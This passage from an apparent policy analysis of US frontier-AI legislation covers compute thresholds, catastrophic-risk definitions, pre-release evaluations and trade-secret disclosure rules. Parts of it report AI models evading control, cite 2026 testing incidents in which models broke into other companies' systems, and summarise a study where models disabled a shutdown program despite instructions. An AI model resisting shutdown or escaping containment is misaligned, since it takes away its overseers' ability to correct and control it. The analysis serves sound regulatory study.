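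Agency rules can change quickly, which is a serious problem for developers because they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before they have anything to sell. For example, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, an export-control regulation that imposed requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the framework. A statute is harder to change, which protects both developers and the public.

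Transition rules can remove much of this uncertainty. The FRONTIER Act applies a changed threshold only to obligations that arise after the change takes effect. That is enough when the threshold rises. If officials could also lower it, a developer might start a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, only for the threshold to fall to 3 × 10^25 before the model is released. Exempting runs that began before the change would protect such a developer. It would also encourage companies to start runs early, so the exemption should expire after a year or so.

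### What US courts require

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress cannot hand that power to anyone else. In practice, Congress may let an agency decide a great deal, as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a scheme in which an agency sets the charges that fund telephone and internet access. The majority asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The dissenters would have applied a stricter test.

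The FRONTIER Act's clause should easily pass as a lawful delegation. Congress has set the starting figures, stated the aim and listed the factors to consider, and the official can only increase the figures, which reduces the number of companies with duties. Changing "increase" to "adjust" would widen the delegation, because the official could then impose duties on companies that Congress had left out. The stated aim would probably still suffice, but a numerical range would make the clause safer. The statute could let the Under Secretary set the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and require a new law for anything outside that range.

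A power to adjust a threshold needs more care when violations can lead to prison, as they can under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances, and so create new criminal liability. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance when it delegates power that carries criminal penalties. It found the drug law specific enough either way, because the Attorney General first had to find an imminent hazard to public safety and consider listed factors. An AI statute could likewise require a specific finding and consideration of listed factors before a threshold is changed.

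*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the best reading is, though they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. The Court also recognised that a statute can expressly authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details. A court then checks that the delegation is constitutional and that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sound reasons.

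It therefore matters more than it used to whether a statute expressly lets an agency change a coverage definition or only leaves a word in it unclear. Suppose the Under Secretary issued a regulation to cover more distilled models by counting a teacher model's training compute as part of the student's. The FRONTIER Act does not mention teacher models. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have argued that the text was ambiguous and its reading reasonable. Today a court would ask whether the "computing power" used to train the student includes the teacher's, and it could easily answer no.

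The bill expressly tells the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification", but those criteria must stay "within the meaning of" the statutory definition, which concerns how the developer deploys a model. A regulation that treated a dangerous fine-tune as substantial when the developer had not changed how it deployed the model would be open to challenge. If Congress wants officials to close such gaps later, it has to give them the power to change the counting rules and the definition of a modification, as well as the figure of 10^26.

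Congress also lacks the check that the EU AI Act gives the European Parliament. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let one chamber cancel an executive decision, because any act with legal effect must pass both chambers and go to the President. S. 2938 complies with this ruling by requiring a joint resolution before a new definition takes effect. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by contrast, a regulation stands unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The Senate can pass such a resolution by simple majority within a limited period, although the President can veto it. This default is better for a threshold that loses accuracy every month, because Congress has to vote only when it objects to a change.

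## Which risks the review should cover

A law must specify which dangers a review should look for, as well as which models it covers and when the review takes place. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both specify the dangers by defining "catastrophic risk". The definition determines what a large developer's safety framework has to address, which harms count as reportable incidents and, in the federal bill, when the government may stop a model. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the definition in the June draft of the federal legislation largely matched those in the state laws, so any fault in it affects most American law on frontier AI.

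### The American definition, element by element

Both texts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will materially contribute to harm above a stated amount by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things.

Neither text defines "foreseeable and material". A risk is presumably foreseeable if a careful developer could have anticipated it, so a company could not plead ignorance of a danger that its own tests had pointed to. "Material" sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, yet the developer could call the risk immaterial because the attack almost certainly won't happen. In *Basic v. Levinson*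 (1988), a securities case, the Supreme Court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude to decide whether it was material. A court that borrowed this test would treat the risk of such an attack as material, and a legislature could remove the doubt by writing the test into the definition.

A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being its sole cause. A model that solves a terrorist group's hardest production problem has materially contributed, even if the group does everything else itself. It is much less clear whether saving the group only two weeks in a year of work would count.

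The harm must be the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. On a natural reading, deaths and injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property does not qualify. The two thresholds are of the same order of magnitude. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at between $13 million and $14 million, which puts 51 deaths at roughly $700 million.

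Property includes intangible property, such as data or money in an account. The federal bill excludes losses in share value, but neither text makes clear whether lost business counts. If a cyberattack shut down a payment network for a week, repairs might cost $150 million while shops lost $3 billion in sales. The attack would count as catastrophic only if a court treated the lost sales as lost property.

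The listed routes to harm differ slightly between Counsel Stack's copy of the California law and the bill from the US House of Representatives.

| Route | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Acting without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | The same |
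| Evading control | Control by the developer or user | The same |

The added words "or cyber weapon" extend the federal bill to attacks that SB 53 leaves out. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully oversees it. A criminal gang that directed a model through every step of an attack on a power grid would fall outside California's list, unless the model also evaded someone's control. The federal bill would cover that attack, but it does not define a cyber weapon, and a program that finds flaws in software is as useful to people who repair them as to those who exploit them.

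Many deaths would not qualify under any of these routes. If a hospital's model recommended wrong doses, nurses approved them and 60 patients died, the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime by itself or evaded anyone's control. Both texts leave ordinary malfunctions to other fields of law, such as product liability.

They also exclude three sources of risk: information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. The government exclusion removes lawful American military use from the definition, but not a foreign army's use of the same model.

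### Frauds, near misses and textbook knowledge

Suppose AI agents, with no human supervising them, trick a million people out of $5,000 each. The total is $5 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list, so coverage depends on whether this is a "single incident". If one operator started the whole campaign with one instruction, a court might well find that it is. If 10,000 criminals each used the model to steal $500,000, the total would be the same, but there would be no single incident, and the criminals would be supervising the model.

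Insurance contracts deal with this problem by treating losses from one cause as one event. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Adding "or a series of incidents with a common cause" to the present definition would clearly cover the automated campaign. It would still not cover the 10,000 separate criminals, but ordinary criminal law is probably the better tool against them.

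An attack that causes $900 million in damage falls just short of the $1 billion limit. The shortfall matters much less before release than afterwards, because nobody can forecast damage that precisely. If analysts expected $900 million but could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way, the chance of exceeding $1 billion would be about 46 percent (assuming a lognormal distribution with a median of $900 million, in which one standard deviation is a factor of three). A reviewer would have to treat the risk as catastrophic. After an attack, the same shortfall could determine whether the developer has to report it as a catastrophe.

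Both texts exclude information that is accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is harder to apply when a model explains how to make a toxin by combining steps that an expert could find in forty textbooks and papers. Forty scattered sources are hardly similar to one ordered protocol with the errors removed, so the exclusion should not apply. It also covers only information, and a model that identifies the mistake in a failed experiment from a photograph is doing something no textbook can do.

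SB 53 handles this case well, since such help is expert-level assistance. The federal bill is harder to apply here because it requires assistance that is not publicly available. A developer could argue that anything an expert can assemble in a library is publicly available. It could also point to a competitor's downloadable model that gives the same help, because this requirement, unlike the exclusion, does not disregard other foundation models. After the release of one dangerous open-weight model, the same help from any later model could then fall outside the weapons route. Repeating the words "from a source other than a foundation model" in that route would prevent this.

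The 2026 break-ins during testing caused no harm near the statutory amounts. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that, according to the laboratories' own disclosures, no incident had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the definition concerns what could happen, and a developer that has seen its model break into another company can no longer call an unsupervised cyberattack unforeseeable. The incidents are therefore relevant to the review of the next model.

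Reporting rules often depend on actual harm. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Anthropic kept that condition in the framework it published in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by seeking new language on containing models.

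The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require reports of attempts to evade oversight, thefts of weights, certain dangerous capabilities and near misses, without setting a harm threshold. A near miss is a case in which serious harm was reasonably likely and failed to occur only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's incompetence. Near misses are a better basis for reporting than the number of deaths because they are the main evidence a government can have about disasters that have never happened.

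### Shorter lists and Anthropic's draft

Some proposals would have reviewers look for fewer dangers than the definition covers, and others for many more.

| Text | Risks | Degree of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | Classified threshold |
| American AI Security Act | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Review of capabilities by the NSA |
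| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, and imminent |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | The routes in the table above | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" | "Significant impact" on the EU market |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | Public harm, market power, treatment of workers, use of data | No fixed amount |

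According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act's list of risks covers what a model could help people do and does not name evasion of control. A reviewer testing for cyberattacks would probably notice if a model can break out of a closed network, but would have no separate duty to check whether it tends to do so without being asked.

The summer's incidents appear to have made that omission harder to defend. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to vet models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. By September, the group had signed a coalition letter that cited models "escaping human oversight" as a reason for mandatory independent evaluation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

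Anthropic's draft bill includes evasion of control but otherwise gives the government less room to act. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing the bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's summary of that report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53, and only if the harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could not block a model for helping someone make nerve gas, or for running an extortion campaign without hacking anyone or evading its developer's control.

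Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other federal agency or officer could halt a model's development, release or internal use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

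A judge is a reasonable safeguard against political abuse, and Anthropic has reason to want one. CNA reports that the government banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Courts can also act within days in an emergency. But a judge would have to assess claims about viruses or software flaws without expert staff, and would probably rely on whichever side explained the evidence better.

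The word "imminent" is the more serious limit, because a standard that requires urgency is badly suited to decisions that cannot be undone. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and no known group is preparing an attack. The danger may not be imminent on the day of release. Two years later a group may start work, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights.

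The FRONTIER Act also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk" for an emergency order, but defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since a catastrophic risk is a possibility of harm, it is arguably present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if any attack is years away. The literal definition would therefore allow emergency orders in far more cases than the word "imminent" suggests. A court might resist that reading because it makes "imminent" almost redundant. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, evidently reads the power narrowly, since it wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Congress should state which reading it intends.

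### Systemic risk and wider lists

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model into thousands of products built on it. The definition does not set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

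The $5 billion in small frauds would probably qualify, because the definition does not require a single incident and the harm spreads through wide use. But a definition this broad is also vague, because a developer cannot calculate what counts as a significant impact on society.

A code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 makes the definition more manageable by listing specific risks. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour by deception or similar means. They must also look for other systemic risks their model may pose.

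American proposals that list more risks mostly go beyond testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate opens by listing civil liberties, economic competitiveness and healthy labour markets among the things advanced AI could endanger. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released an outline of a National AI Charter Act in October. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a public charter, which Congress would have to approve for those worth $1 billion or more. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not compel employees to train systems designed to replace them. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release. In the House, Jayapal also co-leads the AI Civil Rights Act, which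 addresses algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing.

### How long should the list be?

The best argument for a short list of risks is that a reviewer can test for each one. A laboratory can measure whether a model can navigate a simulated company network, but not how the model will affect wages, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it over several years. Discrimination is partly testable. A tester can submit the same job application under different names and compare the scores, but one foundation model may behave differently in each employer's software, so it makes more sense to test each hiring product than the model beneath it.

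A short list also makes a decision easier to defend in court. If an agency blocks a model, the developer will probably sue, and a judge can examine the record of a simulated attack more easily than a prediction about the labour market. Manipulation raises an additional problem in the United States, because an official who held back a model that might mislead voters would come close to judging lawful speech, which the First Amendment protects.

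Longer lists of risks also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models and the errors are independent, testing for three risks would flag about 14 percent of harmless models at least once, and testing for twelve would flag about 46 percent. That may be tolerable if a flag leads to a second look, but it would be very expensive if a flag delayed release.

Supporters of a longer list reply that a short one concentrates on disasters that have not happened and neglects harms that people already suffer. They are right that a court will rarely find $1 billion in damage or 51 casualties when a model treats many people slightly unfairly. But that does not make a review before release the remedy. Market power, for instance, belongs to a company, and no test of its latest model would reveal it. Jayapal's outline proposes limits on ownership to address market power.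 The coalition letter likewise calls for independent evaluation of advanced models but treats child safety in chatbots as a separate measure that also deserves Congress's attention.

A stronger objection is that any list reflects what its drafters feared when they wrote it. Evaluators who test only for listed dangers are likely to miss a new one. The EU names specific risks and also imposes a duty to look for others, which addresses this problem better than the American definitions do. A US statute could limit the power to delay a release to risks on the short list, require developers to report any other severe risk they find, and let an agency add a risk to the list by regulation once evaluators can test for it.

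Even a short list depends on some evaluation methods that, as the Institute for Security and Technology objected, do not yet exist.

### What tests can establish about the short list

The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The difference in performance between two such groups is called uplift, and the exclusion for public information depends on it.

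In the group with AI, about four people (5.2 percent) completed the central tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

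The trial therefore shows that models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, though the models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Newer models are more capable, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from them than a novice does.

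Reviewers would also have too little time to run a trial like this one. The tasks took place over a summer and the results appeared six months later, whereas the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension. On that schedule, reviewers would have to rely on question sets and shorter exercises, and the trial suggests that good scores on those may overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

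Cyber evaluations come closer to the real activity because testers can build a realistic network on a computer. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had Anthropic's model attack a simulated company network. The attack required 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

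That is strong evidence that a model can carry out a long attack by itself. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The result also dates from April 2026, before OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

Evasion of control is the hardest risk to assess because testers need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks and then let them discover that a program was about to shut them down. Some models disabled the program, even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions of the experiment, they did so in up to 97 percent of trials.

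The rate varied considerably with the wording and position of the instruction, so no single figure describes how likely a model is to resist. The models also date from 2025 and could attack only a small program. The experiment shows that this behaviour occurs under some conditions, which justifies stronger controls, but reviewers cannot infer from it how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use.

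None of these tests measures deaths or dollars, so to conclude that a model poses a catastrophic risk, a reviewer has to combine the test result with estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how well defences would hold and how much damage would follow. A reviewer's finding before release will therefore be mostly a judgement about these factors, even though the thresholds in the statute look precise.

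### Automated AI research

Some legislators want reviewers to examine whether a model can do AI research without people. This ability can lead to harm but does not cause it directly, so it does not belong on the same list as cyberattacks. A model that designs a better training method might speed up medical research, or it might help produce a successor that evades control. Under the definition of catastrophic risk, a prosecutor or regulator would have to trace harm from the successor back to the model that helped build it, which could be very difficult.

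It still deserves scrutiny, because it changes how quickly the other risks can arise. If AI doubles the speed of a developer's progress, an assessment every six months has to cover what used to be a year of change. Tests may become outdated between reviews, and people may check less of the work that goes into each new model.

The reworked FRONTIER Act would treat recursive self-improvement separately, with disclosure and audit duties, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. This is sensible because disclosure does not require anyone to prove that automated research will cause a disaster, and auditors can examine how far research has been automated.

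Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report within seven days of learning that a covered model can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if they also know or reasonably believe that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill because he says officials need to identify such risks before they grow.

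The clause applies when a model shows the ability "when unprompted", but researchers normally prompt a model to run experiments or write training code. A model that automated most of a laboratory's work when instructed to might therefore never trigger a report. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this. The bill would also bar governments from using the reported information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. That encourages honest reports, though agencies could still use the information to prevent a danger to the public.

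The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August, would require federal pre-deployment evaluations to test a model's ability to do AI research autonomously, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Evaluators could also ask for the developer's figures on AI-assisted work, including estimates of how much is completed without human review. Those figures may be more informative than a test because they show how the company uses the model. But participation would remain voluntary, so a developer could avoid disclosing them by not taking part.

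### The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks

After identifying a risk, a reviewer must decide how much of it is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act has a general standard for this. Risk controls are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. The licensed outside assessors of very large developers would apply it. In symbols, the model passes if

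B > p × H

where B is the value of the anticipated benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would cause. With several possible catastrophes, the assessor would add up p × H for each.

Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. The standard also reflects the fact that no useful technology is free of risk. Drug regulators similarly weigh benefits against risks, but they have trials that measure both in the same patients, while AI assessors have no comparable data on either.

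Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion, and the feared catastrophe is a pandemic that kills a million people. At $13 million per life, the harm is $13 trillion, so the model passes if the probability of the pandemic is below about 0.15 percent, or one in 650. If one expert estimates the probability at one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1.3 billion and the model passes. If another estimates it at one in 100, the expected harm is $130 billion and the model fails. The tests described above cannot show which expert is right.

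The balancing standard also doesn't require cheap improvements. If a model's expected harm is $10 billion and its benefits are $20 billion, it passes, even if a $50 million safeguard might cut the expected harm in half. Negligence law handles this better by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. The bill could require both a favourable balance and every safeguard that is clearly worth its cost.

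Under the bill, the assessor weighs benefits of any size against only catastrophic risks. If a court treated a million small frauds as separate incidents, they would not affect the result, but the convenience gained by a million customers would. The bill does not specify whether a developer's profits count as benefits, or whether the assessor should compare the model with no model at all or with models already on sale. A new model adds much less than its total value if a nearly equal product already exists.

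The standard also affects emergency referrals. An assessor must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce if its risks outweigh its benefits in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who found an imminent risk but judged the benefits to be larger would not have to refer the model, although the Secretary could still act independently. If assessors had to refer every model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a public official would make that judgement instead.

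*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests an alternative that does not require estimating benefits. Government agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards each level requires, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories. A medical model and a trivial one with the same dangerous ability would need the same protection. This ignores the difference in their value, but assessors would only have to judge danger and safeguards, which they can judge better than a product's future benefits.

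## Trade secrets in law: what a disclosure duty may demand

To assess any of these risks, a reviewer needs information that developers normally keep confidential, and testing produces more of it. Sharing this information, and especially publishing it, would sometimes destroy trade secrets, but this is true of far less of what a review produces than developers tend to claim.

### The legal test

The main US definition of a trade secret, 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and independent discovery, but not theft or bribery.

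The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets nearly the same test. Information qualifies if it is not generally known or readily accessible to specialists in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities or the public in the public interest. A disclosure duty may therefore cover a secret that the directive protects against competitors and thieves.

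| Item | Trade secret? |
|---|---|
| Weights of a hosted model | Almost certainly |
| Weights that anyone can download | No |
| Architecture | Usually for the exact design, not for features described in published papers |
| Training data | Often for the mixture and the cleaning methods, rarely for the fact that the developer used a well-known public dataset |
| Training compute | Possibly for an exact figure, hardly for the fact that it exceeds a threshold |
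| Test methods | Not for public benchmarks, possibly for private questions and tools |
| Test results | Often before release, much less often afterwards |
| Safeguard details | Often for the design of a filter, not for the fact that the developer uses one |

A more precise compute figure reveals more to competitors. Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a competitor guesses from the model's speed that it has 500 billion active parameters. With the formula from the chapter on compute, the competitor can estimate that the model was trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is useful for planning its own run. If the developer discloses only that training took more than 10^26 operations, the competitor learns that the model was trained on more than 33 trillion tokens, which it could probably have guessed.

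Test results become harder to protect as trade secrets once a model is on sale, because a competitor can buy access and run the same test. Results for a version without refusals stay secret longer, since customers never get that version. A bad result is a weak candidate for protection even if it is still secret. Disclosing it may hurt sales, but knowing that another company's model gives dangerous help with nerve agents does little to help a competitor build a better one.

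### Secret information and dangerous information

An outside tester might find a prompt that makes a hosted model ignore its safeguards and answer questions about pathogens. The prompt may not be a trade secret, because the tester found it by using a product on sale, but publishing it could still help someone build a weapon. By contrast, a method for removing duplicates from web pages may be worth millions to a competitor and pose no danger to anyone.

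Trade-secret law protects the owner, so the owner can choose to publish or sell the secret. A developer should not be free to do the same with information whose release would endanger other people. The public interest can justify publishing a trade secret, for example when customers need to know about a hazard, but it is the reason to withhold dangerous information.

How long information needs to stay secret also varies. A trade secret can last for decades if nobody leaks it. A way around a safeguard on a hosted model stops being dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw, and publishing it may then help other developers. If people have already downloaded the model, the danger may never end.

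If a statute puts both kinds of information in one exemption for "confidential information", the developer may end up deciding which results are too dangerous to disclose. The developer knows best what a competitor could use, but it has a motive to call an embarrassing result dangerous. A government official with security expertise is a better judge of danger, and can often separate a finding from the method behind it. For example, the public can use the finding that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, and disclosing it would not show an attacker how to get that help.

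### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule covers trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had submitted data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products, and Congress had twice changed what the agency could do with the data.

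| When Monsanto submitted the data | Law at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Silent on disclosure | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The agency could not publish data marked as trade secrets | It could be |
| After the 1978 amendments | The agency could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

The outcome depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed over the data. If the government had explicitly promised secrecy, Monsanto could expect it, and the government had to honour that expectation or pay for breaking it. Monsanto had no such expectation when the law openly provided for publication, because a company that disliked the terms could keep its data and not sell the product in the United States.

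An AI law could easily repeat this history. If Congress promised in 2027 to keep evaluation files secret and decided in 2029 to publish them, it might have to compensate developers for the files submitted in those two years. It could publish files submitted after the change at much less legal risk. The Court also held that a company with a claim for compensation generally cannot stop the federal government from disclosing the data. Congress would therefore usually owe compensation for a mistake, which could be enormous for a model's weights but small for a table of scores.

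Warning companies that their trade secrets may be published does not always make publication constitutional. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them if that could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the scheme as an unconstitutional taking. According to the lead opinion, the companies had good reason to expect secrecy, publication would destroy the value of their recipes, and the state gave them nothing comparable to a pesticide registration in return.

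The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a different result in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). An Oregon law requires drug makers to report the reasons for large price increases, along with costs and profits. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, the drug makers' association, argued that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking.

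The judges applied the usual test for regulations that reduce the value of property, which weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the regulation's economic effect and the character of the government's action. They found Oregon's law nearly identical to the pesticide law after 1978, because it authorised disclosure in advance and drug makers work in a heavily regulated market. They noted that publishing part of a collection of data may leave much of its value intact. Similarly, an AI developer that had to name ten of its forty data sources could still keep the proportions secret.

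But PhRMA had attacked the law as a whole, so it had to show that no disclosure under the exception could be lawful. A company could still claim compensation for a particular disclosure. PhRMA (2026) told the Supreme Court that the ruling bars drug makers from ever bringing takings claims, which overstates what the judges decided.

The reasoning applies less clearly to AI than to drugs. Pesticides and medicines need official approval before sale, and their makers have faced disclosure rules for decades. No US law in force requires approval for an AI model, and frontier developers have had to report safety information only since 2023, with gaps. A developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could exchange for almost half the crop. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Horne*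 partly because it involved physical goods and an ordinary food. In *Horne* itself, the Supreme Court distinguished laws that make the sale of hazardous substances conditional on disclosing their hazards. A court would probably allow a duty to disclose the dangers of frontier models if it considered them similar to hazardous substances, but it might not if it considered them ordinary software.

The Supreme Court may soon clarify the rule. PhRMA has asked it to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy, as SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) reports. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

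### Records the government holds

Information given to a federal agency can also become public through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request agency records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that the agency obtained from a person.

For decades, courts generally held that information a company had to submit to the government was confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received in food stamp payments. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and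 the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

This makes it easier for AI developers to keep their files from the public, even when the contents are not trade secrets. But a developer that publishes its benchmark scores in every launch announcement can hardly say it customarily keeps them private. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee that releasing a file would harm an interest the exemption protects before they can withhold it, unless another law forbids disclosure.

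Exemption 4 may not cover results that the government produces itself. If an agency's own staff test a model, the agency has not obtained the score from the developer, although parts of the report may reveal information the developer supplied. Congress should therefore decide how to treat government test results, since a rule on "information submitted by developers" might not cover them.

Dangerous information needs its own legal protection from disclosure. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy refused to release maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State, citing an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court held that the exemption did not apply, however sensible the Navy's worry was, and suggested that the government could classify such records, use another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. A tester's unclassified list of ways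 to defeat a model's safeguards could raise the same problem.

The clearest solution is Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. A statute passed since late 2009 qualifies only if it specifically cites that exemption. Drafters who write only that dangerous test details "shall remain confidential" could therefore fail to protect them.

The federal Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for officials to release trade secrets without legal authority, so a statute meant to make an agency publish part of a developer's file should expressly authorize it to do so.

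### When a duty to publish compels speech

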